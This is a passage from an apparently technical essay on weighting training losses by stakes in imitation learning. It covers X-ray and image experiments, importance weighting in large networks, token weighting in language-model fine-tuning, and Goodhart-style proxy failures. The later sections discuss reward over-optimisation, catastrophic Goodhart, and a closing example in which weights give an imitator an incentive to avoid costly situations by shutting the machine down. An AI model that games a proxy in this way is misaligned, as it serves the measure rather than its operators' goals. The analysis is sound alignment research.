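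The X-ray experiments trained a 121-layer network on 70% of 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of fourteen diseases or "no finding". The other experiments used an image model with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Both networks had already been trained on other images.

In most of the tests, they chose one class and gave it 99 times the weight of every other class. In one further test, they weighted each class in the X-rays by the inverse of its frequency. They then compared two methods, with five training runs each:

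- Weighted training minimised the weighted log loss.
- After-training weighting minimised ordinary log loss. Afterwards, it multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to sum to one.

They measured both methods by the weighted loss, which is exactly what weighted training tries to minimise. They also measured classification utility, in which each correctly classified image earns the weight of its class. The averages over five runs were:

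| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, after-training weighting | Reduction in loss | Increase in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
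| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Weighting after training had a lower average loss than weighted training in every test. In every test except the one for infiltration, its worst run beat weighted training's best run. For pneumonia, it was ahead after every pass through the training data.

Utility changed less, because a better probability increases it only if the model then chooses a different class. The large reduction in loss for cats is only 0.009 in absolute terms, because the loss was already very small. The increase in utility for pneumonia is more substantial but less certain. Pneumonia accounts for about 0.3% of the training images, so if it is equally common in the test images, they include only about 55 cases.

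The costs still have to be included at some stage. When Autor and colleagues used the unweighted pneumonia model without adjusting its probabilities, it did worse on both measures than the model trained with weights. Elkan had conjectured that putting costs into training might make little difference compared with using them in the decision. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including the costs in the decision-making strategy matters more than the stage at which they are included.

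#### Do heavy weights reduce the gain from learning?

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two tasks. The model has to learn to tell the images apart, and it also has to turn what it has learned into an output. A weight of 99 leads to the right output for a given state of knowledge, but it changes how much the loss falls when the model learns something new.

Suppose that half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and the model learns to divide them into two equal groups with probabilities of 20% and 80%. This useful distinction reduces ordinary log loss by 28%. With pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, the best output is 99% before the division, and 96% and 99.7% for the two groups afterwards. The outputs hardly differ, and the weighted loss falls by only 15%. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so a flatter loss may lead to a model that has learned less. Multiplying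 the whole loss by a constant doesn't help, because developers would normally compensate with smaller training steps.

But the effect reverses at low probabilities. Suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia, and the model learns to divide all the patients into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 1.9%. Ordinary log loss falls by 9%, and the weighted loss falls by 21%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the slope of the weighted loss can be steeper at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training might then be better in some settings.

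Undoing the tilt in the outputs turns the weighted loss into the conditional likelihood score, a repaired score that forecasters use, apart from a constant. Compared with log loss, that score emphasises thresholds around 1% much more than thresholds around 50%. Heavy weights therefore shift the gain from learning towards low probabilities.

This makes the explanation less convincing for the X-rays than for the photographs. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, so most of the predictions for it should be very low, and in the two-class calculation weighting increases the gain from learning when predictions are very low. The calculation may not hold for fifteen classes, because a heavy weight on pneumonia also makes it relatively less important to tell the other diseases apart. But the experiments don't measure the gain from learning separately, so they can't show that a smaller gain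 caused the difference.

#### The cost in data

Another possible explanation is the noise that heavy weights add to training. If every example is equally noisy, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to Σw² / (Σw)², whereas the variance of an unweighted average is proportional to 1/n. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted examples that would be equally noisy:

(Σw)² / Σw².

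The earlier figure of 396 is the effective sample size when 100 of 10,000 cases have a weight of 99 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 19,800 and their squares to 990,000, and 19,800² / 990,000 = 396. With a weight of 10 instead of 99, the effective sample size is about 5,970, and with a weight of 1,000 it is about 121. As the weight increases further, the effective sample size approaches 100, the number of heavily weighted cases.

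Whether the added sampling noise matters depends on how large an error the weight removes. In the stop-button example, a weight of 99 raised the imitator's single stopping rate from 5.9% to 50%. Sampling noise would typically move the weighted rate by about 1.1 percentage points and the unweighted rate by about 0.2, which is negligible next to a 44-point change. A network with millions of parameters can fit the noise in far more ways. The formula is only a rough guide for such a network, because it describes a single estimate shared by all the cases.

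For the pneumonia test, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 3,500, compared with roughly 64,000 training images. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation, since in standard statistical theory an unweighted estimate is better than a weighted one when all observations are equally noisy. They object that unweighted training should then do better even without any adjustment afterwards, and it doesn't. This doesn't rule out noise, because unadjusted probabilities are fitted to the wrong target for a weighted loss and could do worse even if they were much less noisy.

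Noise fits the X-ray results fairly well. The effective sample size is about 12% of the actual one for infiltration, where the difference between the methods was smallest, and 4% to 6% for the other three diseases. Noise fits the photograph results less well, because the effective sample size for cats is also about 12% of the actual one, yet cats had the largest percentage difference.

Autor and colleagues picked the stage of each training run that scored best on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice. For pneumonia, the best results came within the first ten of 40 passes through the data, so insufficient training is an unlikely explanation. An earlier study by three of the same researchers, with only two classes, found differences in the same direction that were statistically significant but economically small. The newer results appeared in a working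 paper without peer review.

### Which costs can wait until after training?

The theorems favour using costs in training and the experiments favour applying them afterwards, but they concern different situations. Large pre-trained networks can represent very complicated patterns, so they may come close to the true relationship for these images. In that case, Elmachtoub and colleagues also find that maximum likelihood can do better than training with costs. The type of cost matters too, because a class weight depends only on the true class. A developer can therefore apply it after training by multiplying the predicted probabilities by the weights and rescaling, which loses nothing if those probabilities are accurate.

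If the probabilities are inaccurate, the developer may still be able to correct the decision by changing the threshold. In the square-root simulation by Elliott and colleagues, the model trained on log loss led to the wrong decision at a threshold of 75%, because it predicted 70% where the truth was 80%. But it ranked the situations in the right order, so lowering the threshold to just under 70% would fix the mistake. The developer could find this threshold by comparing costs on recordings kept out of training. The same correction would work for the straight line in the two-route example. The correction fails if the model ranks the situations in the wrong order, because then no threshold separates those that call for action from the rest.

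Context weights are different, because applying them after training doesn't change any decisions. Suppose that every mistake in a certain situation, whether a missed fault or a needless stop, is 100 times as costly as elsewhere. Multiplying both costs by 100 doesn't change which decision has the lower expected cost, so the threshold stays the same. The weight can affect decisions only during training, by changing where a limited model fits well.

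For example, suppose a model predicts faults from temperature alone, and its log-odds are linear in temperature. Of 10,000 batches, 900 are hot, 100 are cold and 9,000 are at a normal temperature halfway between. Every hot or cold batch has a fault, and no normal batch does. For hot and normal batches, a missed fault costs 2 and a needless stop costs 1. Cold batches contain a product 100 times as valuable, so their costs are 200 and 100. At every temperature, stopping is best if the probability of a fault is above one third. The model can't separate both hot and cold batches from normal ones, because its predictions can only rise with temperature or only fall.

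| Training | Cold | Normal | Hot | Total cost of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted log loss | almost 0% | 2% | 89% | 20,000 |
| Cold batches weighted 100 | 91% | 20% | 0.6% | 1,800 |

Unweighted training produces a model that catches the 900 cheap faults and misses the 100 expensive ones. Changing its threshold afterwards doesn't help much. Cold batches have the lowest predicted probability, so a threshold low enough to stop them stops every batch, including the 9,000 normal ones, at a cost of 9,000. The context weight reverses the slope, and the model then misses only the cheap faults. Decision-focused learning would aim for the same decisions, since no others available to this model cost less.

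The weight reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 392, but it saves 18,200 in costs. If the model could also use the square of the temperature, it could identify both hot and cold batches. Unweighted training would then catch every fault, and the weight would add noise without reducing costs.

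## Do loss weights still matter in large neural networks?

The temperature model needed a weight because it couldn't fit both hot and cold batches. A large neural network can often fit every example in its training data, so it doesn't have to fit one recording worse to fit another better. If the loss on every recording is close to zero, it is still close to zero after the employer multiplies some of the losses by 99.

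The same can be true of outcome weights, which change the target only if the operator's action varies within a context. Detailed sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so a network may be able to fit each recording as a separate context with only one action. That action has a frequency of 100% in its context, which stays at 100% after weighting and rescaling.

However, many different networks can fit the same recordings and still disagree about new situations. Weights could influence which of these networks training produces.

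### An experiment with cats and dogs

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained an image network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, with nine random starting points for each. They recorded how often the networks labelled new images as dogs.

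The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the photographs they had no clear relationship to the share of images labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their starting points. The 82% figure is based on majority votes of nine networks, which are less noisy than single networks. The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network could fit those labels too.

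The effect of loss weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, the share of positive answers took over 100 passes to settle. A normal training run would therefore end while the weights still mattered.

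Regularisation can preserve some of the effect of loss weights. In these experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did so, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern in a small replication. This makes it harder to choose a weight, because the effect of a weight of 99 then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with stakes.

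Removing some photographs of one class changed the final predictions, and giving more weight to the remaining photographs of that class didn't reverse the change. For a network that fits all its training data, giving one recording a weight of 10 doesn't have the same effect as training on ten different recordings.

### Why the effect fades

Suppose there are only two recordings, one in which the operator stopped the machine at a sensor reading of 1 and one in which the operator let it run at a reading of −1. The model's log-odds of a stop are a × reading + b, and the employer gives the stop 99 times the weight of the other recording. Gradient descent on log loss brings b to about ½ log 99, or 2.3. The model's probability of a stop is then above one half at any reading above −2.3/a. This boundary would be at 0 without the weight.

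Raising *a* reduces the loss on both recordings, so training keeps increasing *a*. The boundary moves from −0.23 when *a* is 10 to −0.023 when *a* is 100. The weight still adds 2.3 to the log-odds, but it changes the decision for a smaller and smaller range of readings. This shift is slow, because each increase of 10 in *a* multiplies the training time by about 22,000.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a general version of this result for linear models. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes, training approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, whatever the weights. The distance from that solution shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the training time. If no linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights still affect the solution.

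*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to weights that change during training, such as those that repeatedly emphasise whichever group has the highest loss. It proves that weighted and unweighted training produce almost the same predictions, even on new inputs, for very wide networks trained with squared loss. Regularisation makes a substantial difference only if it clearly worsens the fit to the training data. The paper notes that these assumptions are strong, since real networks aren't infinitely wide and developers often stop training early.

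Part of the explanation is that log loss, for a confident, correct prediction, falls exponentially as the log-odds rise, so multiplying it by 99 is like subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replace it with a loss that falls more slowly, for example as 1/z, where z is the model's score for the correct answer. In the two-recording example, the boundary would then settle at about −0.64. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted log loss. Their theory calls for unusually large weights, of about 1,000 for a class that is ten times rarer. The scores are also no longer log-odds, so an imitator would need a different way to convert them to probabilities before sampling its actions.

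### Between the two extremes

Many models are neither too simple to use their inputs nor large enough to fit every example. Developers often retrain only the last layer of a large network, which leaves relatively few parameters to adjust. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, find that weights still work in this case but have to be larger than usual. Let π be the rare class's share of the examples and δ the number of adjustable parameters per example. To give both classes the same error rate, the weight on the rare class should be

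(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, the usual weight is 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the formula gives 7. Once the number of parameters per example reaches twice the rare class's share, no weight is large enough. For an action that occurs in 1% of recordings, the employer therefore needs more than 50 recordings per parameter. Stromberg and colleagues derive the formula for squared loss and normally distributed inputs, but in their image experiments the best weight also increased as the number of examples fell.

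Weights can also help a network that will eventually fit everything, if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same point, but with an imbalance of 100 to 1, unweighted training takes about ten times as long to learn the rare distinctions as the common ones.

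This may be why weights affected the chest X-ray networks, whose best results for pneumonia came early in training. Byrd and Lipton note that continued training can make a network better at choosing the right class while its log loss on new data gets worse. An imitator that samples its actions needs accurate probabilities, so its developers have a reason to stop training before the weights lose their effect.

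### Weighted tokens in language models

Language model pretraining has usually used most of its text about once. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards repeating a limited supply of text, but a model may still be unable to fit it all. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens could memorise about one bit for every 20 tokens. Such a model has to make trade-offs, so loss weights should still matter.

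During fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, a model that sees the same examples repeatedly may come much closer to fitting all of them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating a small set of long worked solutions can be better than a single pass over a larger set.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rho-1* that selecting which tokens to train on can have a large effect. They trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of curated mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. They then continued training two existing models on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. A token counted towards the loss only if its excess loss was high, meaning that the model in training predicted it much worse than the reference model did. The smaller model trained on the top 60% of tokens and the larger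 one on the top 70%, which amounts to giving those tokens a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

| Model | Average accuracy, all tokens | Average accuracy, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.8% | 66.2% |

These averages cover nine sets of mostly mathematical questions. Part of the gain may come from the curated text, which influenced only the model trained on selected tokens. Without high-quality reference text, Lin and colleagues found an average improvement of at most 3.3%.

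Excess loss depends on which token the writer chose, so it is an outcome weight. Suppose writers continue a sentence with "therefore" 60% of the time and "so" 40%, and the model has already learned these frequencies. If the reference model gives them 90% and 10%, the excess loss is 0.41 for "therefore" and −1.39 for "so". Selecting tokens by excess loss favours "therefore", which moves the model away from the writers' frequencies and towards the reference model's. Lin and colleagues intend this, because they want the model to be better at mathematics, not to copy the web faithfully.

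#### Weighting by the model's own confidence

Several newer fine-tuning methods need no reference model. *PriFT* (2026) describes three, called DFT, TALR and ProFit, that give more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This weighting is meant to avoid harmful changes from examples that don't suit the model.

Such a weight could be dangerous for an imitator. Suppose the weight equals p, the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated action, and training treats the weight as a constant when computing each step. The slope of log loss is −1/p, so the weighted slope is −1, the same as the slope of the linear score, the improper rule that trains an imitator never to take a rare action.

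*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that a weight of w has the same effect on a training step as a target that mixes the demonstrated token, with probability w, and the model's current prediction, with probability 1 − w. Under DFT, if the model gives a stop a 1% chance and the operator then stops the machine, the target probability of a stop for that recording is only about 2%, compared with 100% under ordinary log loss. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the DFT target changes with the model and increasingly concentrates on the most likely outputs.

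The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods that do the opposite and keep the tokens with the highest loss. It warns that loss and probability are poor at separating difficult reasoning steps from noise. Neither measures stakes. A person's name can have high loss when nothing depends on it, and the word "not" can have low loss in a safety instruction where omitting it could kill somebody.

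Token weights can also come from a reward model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses one to decide which words in an answer should change most during reinforcement learning. In one example, an answer guesses "Google" when the clues are insufficient to identify a search engine. The method gives that word a higher weight, which strengthens the training against the guess. Such weights depend on what the reward model scores highly, so they may inherit its errors.

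### Weights based on consequences

A few studies do base weights on real-world consequences. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) trains language models on air traffic control messages and gives the highest weights to altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways. In a second task, the model judges whether a message contains an error and how dangerous it is. The risk level gets a weight of 2 and the written explanation gets 0.5. The paper also multiplies an example's weights by 2 if the risk is extreme and by 0.7 if the message is correct.

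The weights on different parts of the answer can act as context weights, because the context indicates whether a risk level or an explanation comes next. The multipliers for whole examples depend on the right answer, so they are outcome weights. If a message is equally likely to be correct or extremely dangerous, given the model's input, the multipliers alone raise the target probability of "extreme" from 50% to 74%. An airport may want this from a warning system, but it reflects someone's decision to count an extreme case nearly three times as much as a correct one.

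*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) weights medical examples by clinical severity. For every language model tested, at least one of three weightings did better than ordinary log loss. This result probably overstates the benefit, since each model had three chances to beat a single baseline. Mild weights had a limited effect, while heavy weights improved some models substantially but gave less consistent results across models.

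An earlier translation study, *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), trains against errors that people have marked in existing translations. The penalty is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. This goes beyond weighted imitation because it directly lowers the probability of bad translations.

### What this means for stakes weighting

If a network fits all its recordings and trains for long enough, stakes weights may have little effect, whether they are chosen well or badly. An employer who mistakenly weighted taps on the pressure gauge 99 to 1 might get much the same imitator as one who weighted the stops. The choice of weights is likely to matter more in large-scale pretraining and short fine-tuning runs.

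A network that fits every recording can still fail when the guard slips in a way the recordings don't include. This problem can't be detected from the training loss, which is close to zero with or without weights. The cat and dog networks could fit all their training photographs but mislabeled about a fifth of new images. Zhai and colleagues conclude that how such a network handles new inputs depends on its training examples and starting point, so they recommend collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

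## Is a stakes weight a proxy that can fail as rewards do?

Pure imitation doesn't require anyone to state what is good, but stakes weighting requires someone to say how much each situation matters. An employer who can't write a reward that captures the value of a worker's fingers may be no better at deciding how much more weight to give to a hand near the blade than to a machine sitting idle. And if he could decide this reliably, he would have less reason to prefer imitation to a reward.

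Stakes weights might do harm that equal weights would not. The employer will give high weights to the dangers he has thought of. Suppose he gives a weight of 1,000 to situations with a hand near the blade, but it never occurs to him that a loose sleeve can catch in the rollers. An imitator with limited capacity may then become more accurate about hands by becoming less accurate about sleeves. Training would optimise an incomplete statement of what matters, which is also how rewards go wrong.

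Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) to examine when incomplete proxies do harm. In the model, the world has several good features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy leaves some of them out. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because this frees resources for the features the proxy counts. In one example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, maximising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, the total rises slightly. Whether maximising an incomplete proxy does harm, and how much, therefore depends on how much of the omitted features there was to lose.

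### Four types of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection to the goal.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The score and the goal are related differently at extreme values | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for |
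| Causal | Acting on the score changes its relationship to the goal | A teacher who raises grades by altering them |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the score | People who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Every inexact proxy is subject to regressional failure, which in its simplest form only makes the results less good than the score suggests. Extremal failure can make them much worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the source of the basketball example, points out that typical outputs avoid extremal failure and that optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. This is much of imitation's appeal, since an imitator's target is the demonstrator's usual behaviour. A stakes weight could undermine that protection, depending on what the weight is attached to and whether the imitator can influence the situations it meets in training.

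### Errors in context weights

With context weights, the imitator's target is still the operator, but if the weights are wrong, a limited imitator will be accurate in the wrong contexts. The definitions imply a bound on the damage.

Let s(x) be the true stakes in context x and w(x) the employer's weight, both positive. As before, f(x) is how often the context occurs. For any model, define

S = Σ f(x) × s(x) × [misfit in x]

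W = Σ f(x) × w(x) × [misfit in x].

The employer wants S to be low, but he trains on W. Let A be the model with the lowest W in the class and B the model with the lowest S. Let a be the smallest value of s(x)/w(x) in any context, b the largest, and R = b/a. Then

S(A) ≤ b × W(A) ≤ b × W(B) ≤ (b/a) × S(B) = R × S(B).

The outer steps hold because s(x) is never more than b × w(x) and w(x) is never more than s(x)/a. The middle step holds because A has the lowest W. So the stakes-weighted misfit of the trained model is at most R times the best that any model in the class could achieve. If true stakes range from 1 to 1,000, some examples are:

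| Weights | Range of s/w | R |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right within a factor of 3 either way | 1/3 to 3 | 9 |
| Highest and lowest stakes swapped | 1/1,000 to 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Doubling every weight doesn't change R, so the employer only has to judge relative importance, and only roughly. Weights accurate to within a factor of 32 either way have about the same R as equal weights, and more accurate weights have a better guarantee.

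But R depends on the worst errors, so a single forgotten danger is enough to make it large. If the employer's weights are perfect except that the loose sleeve has a weight of 1 instead of 1,000, R is 1,000 again. The bound then no longer guarantees that his weights are better than none, though they may still be useful.

#### Worst cases and typical cases

The bound can't be much tighter without further assumptions. Suppose two contexts are equally common, one with stakes of 1,000 and the other with stakes of 1. Training can produce either of two models. The first has a misfit of 0.010 in the high-stakes context and none in the low-stakes one, while the second has a misfit of 0.011 in the low-stakes context and none in the high-stakes one. Equal weights select the first model, even though its stakes-weighted misfit is 909 times as high as the second's.

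*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves a similar result for squared error when a model is trained on one mix of situations and used on another. This is mathematically close to stakes weighting, since weighting a situation acts like changing how common it is. Suppose that some model in the class is never wrong by more than ε, and that no situation is more than C times as common in the new mix as in the training mix. Even with unlimited data, unweighted training can then select a model whose average squared error in the new mix is almost C × ε². With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, that is 0.25, although a model with a squared error of at most 0.01 was available. As in the two-context example, the selected model's errors are concentrated in the situations that make up most of the new mix.

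They also propose a method that avoids this without anyone knowing the new mix, so nobody would have to state the stakes. It compares each model with every rival, counting only the situations where their predictions differ by at least 3ε, and selects the model that does best against its strongest rival. But the method relies on the class containing a model that is nearly right everywhere. The imitator in the stop-button example has a single stopping rate for situations where the operator's rates are 5% and 95%, so its largest error is at least 45 percentage points. The threshold would then be 135 points, and no two models could be compared because predicted rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

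The stop-button example also shows how far a typical case can be from the bound. Suppose that critical situations truly matter 1,000 times as much as routine ones. Different weights on the critical situations lead to these results:

| Weight | R | Stakes-weighted misfit, relative to the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1,000 | 12 |
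| 0.001 (swapped) | 1,000,000 | 13 |

Swapping the weights is barely worse than using none, because the unweighted imitator already lets the machine run in almost every critical situation. Overstating the stakes tenfold does much less damage than understating them tenfold. Critical situations account for 91% of the total stakes here, so weighting them too heavily does little harm elsewhere.

#### From misfit to harm

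Stakes-weighted misfit isn't the same as harm, but it limits harm. Let s(x) be the difference in value between the best and worst actions the imitator could take in x. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected value it loses there, compared with the operator, is at most s(x) × √(misfit/2). Averaging over the recorded contexts and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected loss ≤ √(½ × average stakes × S).

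If errors in the weights multiply S by R, this limit grows only by a factor of √R. Weights within a factor of 3 of their correct values can at most triple it.

If the model can match the operator in every context, S(B) is zero, and so is R × S(B), so even absurd weights do no harm. Errors in context weights matter less as the model improves, whereas errors in a proxy reward matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Noise in the weights is a regressional error, but it can't lead to an extremal failure, because no context weight favours an action that the operator wouldn't take in that situation.

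#### What the bound leaves out

The bound fails if a weight is zero where the stakes are positive, because R is then infinite. Such a context is an omitted feature in Neth's sense, and training will give up any amount of accuracy there for a small gain elsewhere. The bound also fails if some contexts have no stakes but have positive weights, since a limited model might lose accuracy in important contexts to gain it in those with no stakes. In both cases, a model that can match the operator everywhere still minimises the loss.

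It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss, which requires unlimited data. With limited recordings, weighting can hurt even if the weights are correct. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study models that can match the truth but will face a different mix of situations after training. They prove that, under some technical conditions, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than unweighted log loss, apart from a constant factor. Their bound for weighted log loss is worse, because weighting adds noise and these models have no misfit for it to shift from one situation to another. For models that can't match the truth, they find that weighting is the best method in some specially constructed cases, but their analysis there requires an upper limit on the weights.

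Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models come close to matching the truth, which would favour leaving the loss unweighted. That may hold on average but not for a slipped guard that appears only four times in the recordings. High weights would not help much there either, because the model would still have only those four examples to learn from. *Stratified Learning* (2021) adds that the noise from weighting can increase sharply with the number of input features.

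One compromise is to flatten the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a method from Shimodaira (2000) that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, a situation with stakes of 1,000 gets a weight of about 32. Compared with the full weights, this raises R from 1 to about 32, but it also raises the effective sample size from 121 to about 1,550 when there are 100 critical recordings and 9,900 routine ones.

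Stakes may also have no clear upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory of weighting assumes the correct weights are either bounded or known exactly. An employer who caps his weights at 1,000 when the true stakes reach 100,000 has an R of 100, far better than the 100,000 he would have with equal weights.

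### Errors in outcome weights

Outcome weights change the target, and errors in them change it further. Suppose the operator stops the machine 1% of the time in some context. If the employer gives stops a weight of 10, the imitator's target is to stop it 9% of the time. If the employer types 100 by mistake, the target is 50%. A better model doesn't reduce this error, because it matches the 50% target more closely.

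Outcome weights can also lead to causal failure. Suppose the operator sounds a horn in many dangerous situations, and the employer gives high weights to the moments when she sounds it. The imitator will learn to sound the horn more often without getting better at noticing danger. Gao and colleagues describe the same mistake in reward models. Longer answers may be better because they tend to be more informative, but a model rewarded for length can produce longer answers that are no more informative.

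#### Heavy-tailed errors

Outcome-weighted imitation has the same optimum as maximising a reward with a KL penalty, so results about penalised rewards also apply to it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty may give no protection if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential function.

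They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. Now take a policy that behaves like the original one except that it produces rewards above some high level t with probability 1/t. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such rewards were before:

| Original probability of a reward above t | KL divergence, t = 1,000 | KL divergence, t = 1,000,000 |
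|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.013 | 0.00003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 0.99 | 1.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise the average reward by any amount while its divergence from the original shrinks towards zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy is no better than the original by the true standard. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Of the four types, it is an especially severe regressional failure, because the high scores come almost entirely from error.

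The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. As the penalty weakens, the best policy for the proxy reaches any level of true value, provided that true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues show why independence is important with an example in which only ordinary answers have errors, and answers of unusually high or low value are scored exactly. Very high scores then mostly belong to ordinary answers with large errors, even though the errors are light-tailed.

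El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work without assuming independence.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores on random text and on text from a language model looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. A search for text with extreme scores didn't find a way to exploit the larger model with little KL divergence. Producing the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is mildly reassuring, but they didn't measure the errors directly. They acknowledge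 that errors probably depend on the true value, and this dependence is their preferred explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

#### When do heavy tails matter for stakes weights?

An outcome weight w corresponds to a reward of β log w, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the employer's weights range from 1 to 1,000, the implied rewards differ by at most 6.9β, so they can't have a heavy tail. If the operator takes an action one time in a billion, the action's target probability is at most about one in a million. Kwa and colleagues likewise point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

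Unbounded weights aren't necessarily dangerous either, because the implied reward depends on the logarithm of the weight, which makes its tail much lighter. Suppose the employer weights each action by an estimate of the damage it prevents, and the estimate exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The implied reward then has a light tail, exceeding βt with probability e⁻³ᵗ.

The problem returns if the developer calculates weights as exp(r/β) from a score r with heavy-tailed errors. The average weight is then infinite, so training has no tilted target to approach. With a finite set of recordings, the few whose scores were most overestimated would dominate the loss. The imitator would still copy things that people did, but perhaps only a handful of them.

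Capping the scores prevents this, but it also removes distinctions between extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares for a capped reward and so has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, an employer who caps his weights stops distinguishing between a lost finger and an explosion.

### When the imitator affects the situations it meets

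An imitator trained on a fixed set of recordings cannot change how often a context occurs, so it can lower its loss in a heavily weighted context only by predicting the operator better. If the developer instead lets the imitator run the machine and trains it to minimise its weighted loss over the contexts it reaches, it can also lower its loss by avoiding the heavily weighted ones.

Suppose the machine, when running, meets one critical situation per shift, where the imitator has an unavoidable misfit of 0.04 nats, and the operator switches the machine off at the start of 1% of shifts. With a weight of 1,000 on critical situations, an imitator that switches it off as often as the operator does has a weighted misfit of about 40 per shift. An imitator that switches it off at the start of 99% of shifts has a misfit of 4.5 nats for that decision, but it rarely reaches a critical situation, so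 its total is only about 4.9. With equal weights, the totals would be 0.04 and 4.5 and copying the operator would be better, so in this example the stakes weight creates the incentive to shut the factory down.

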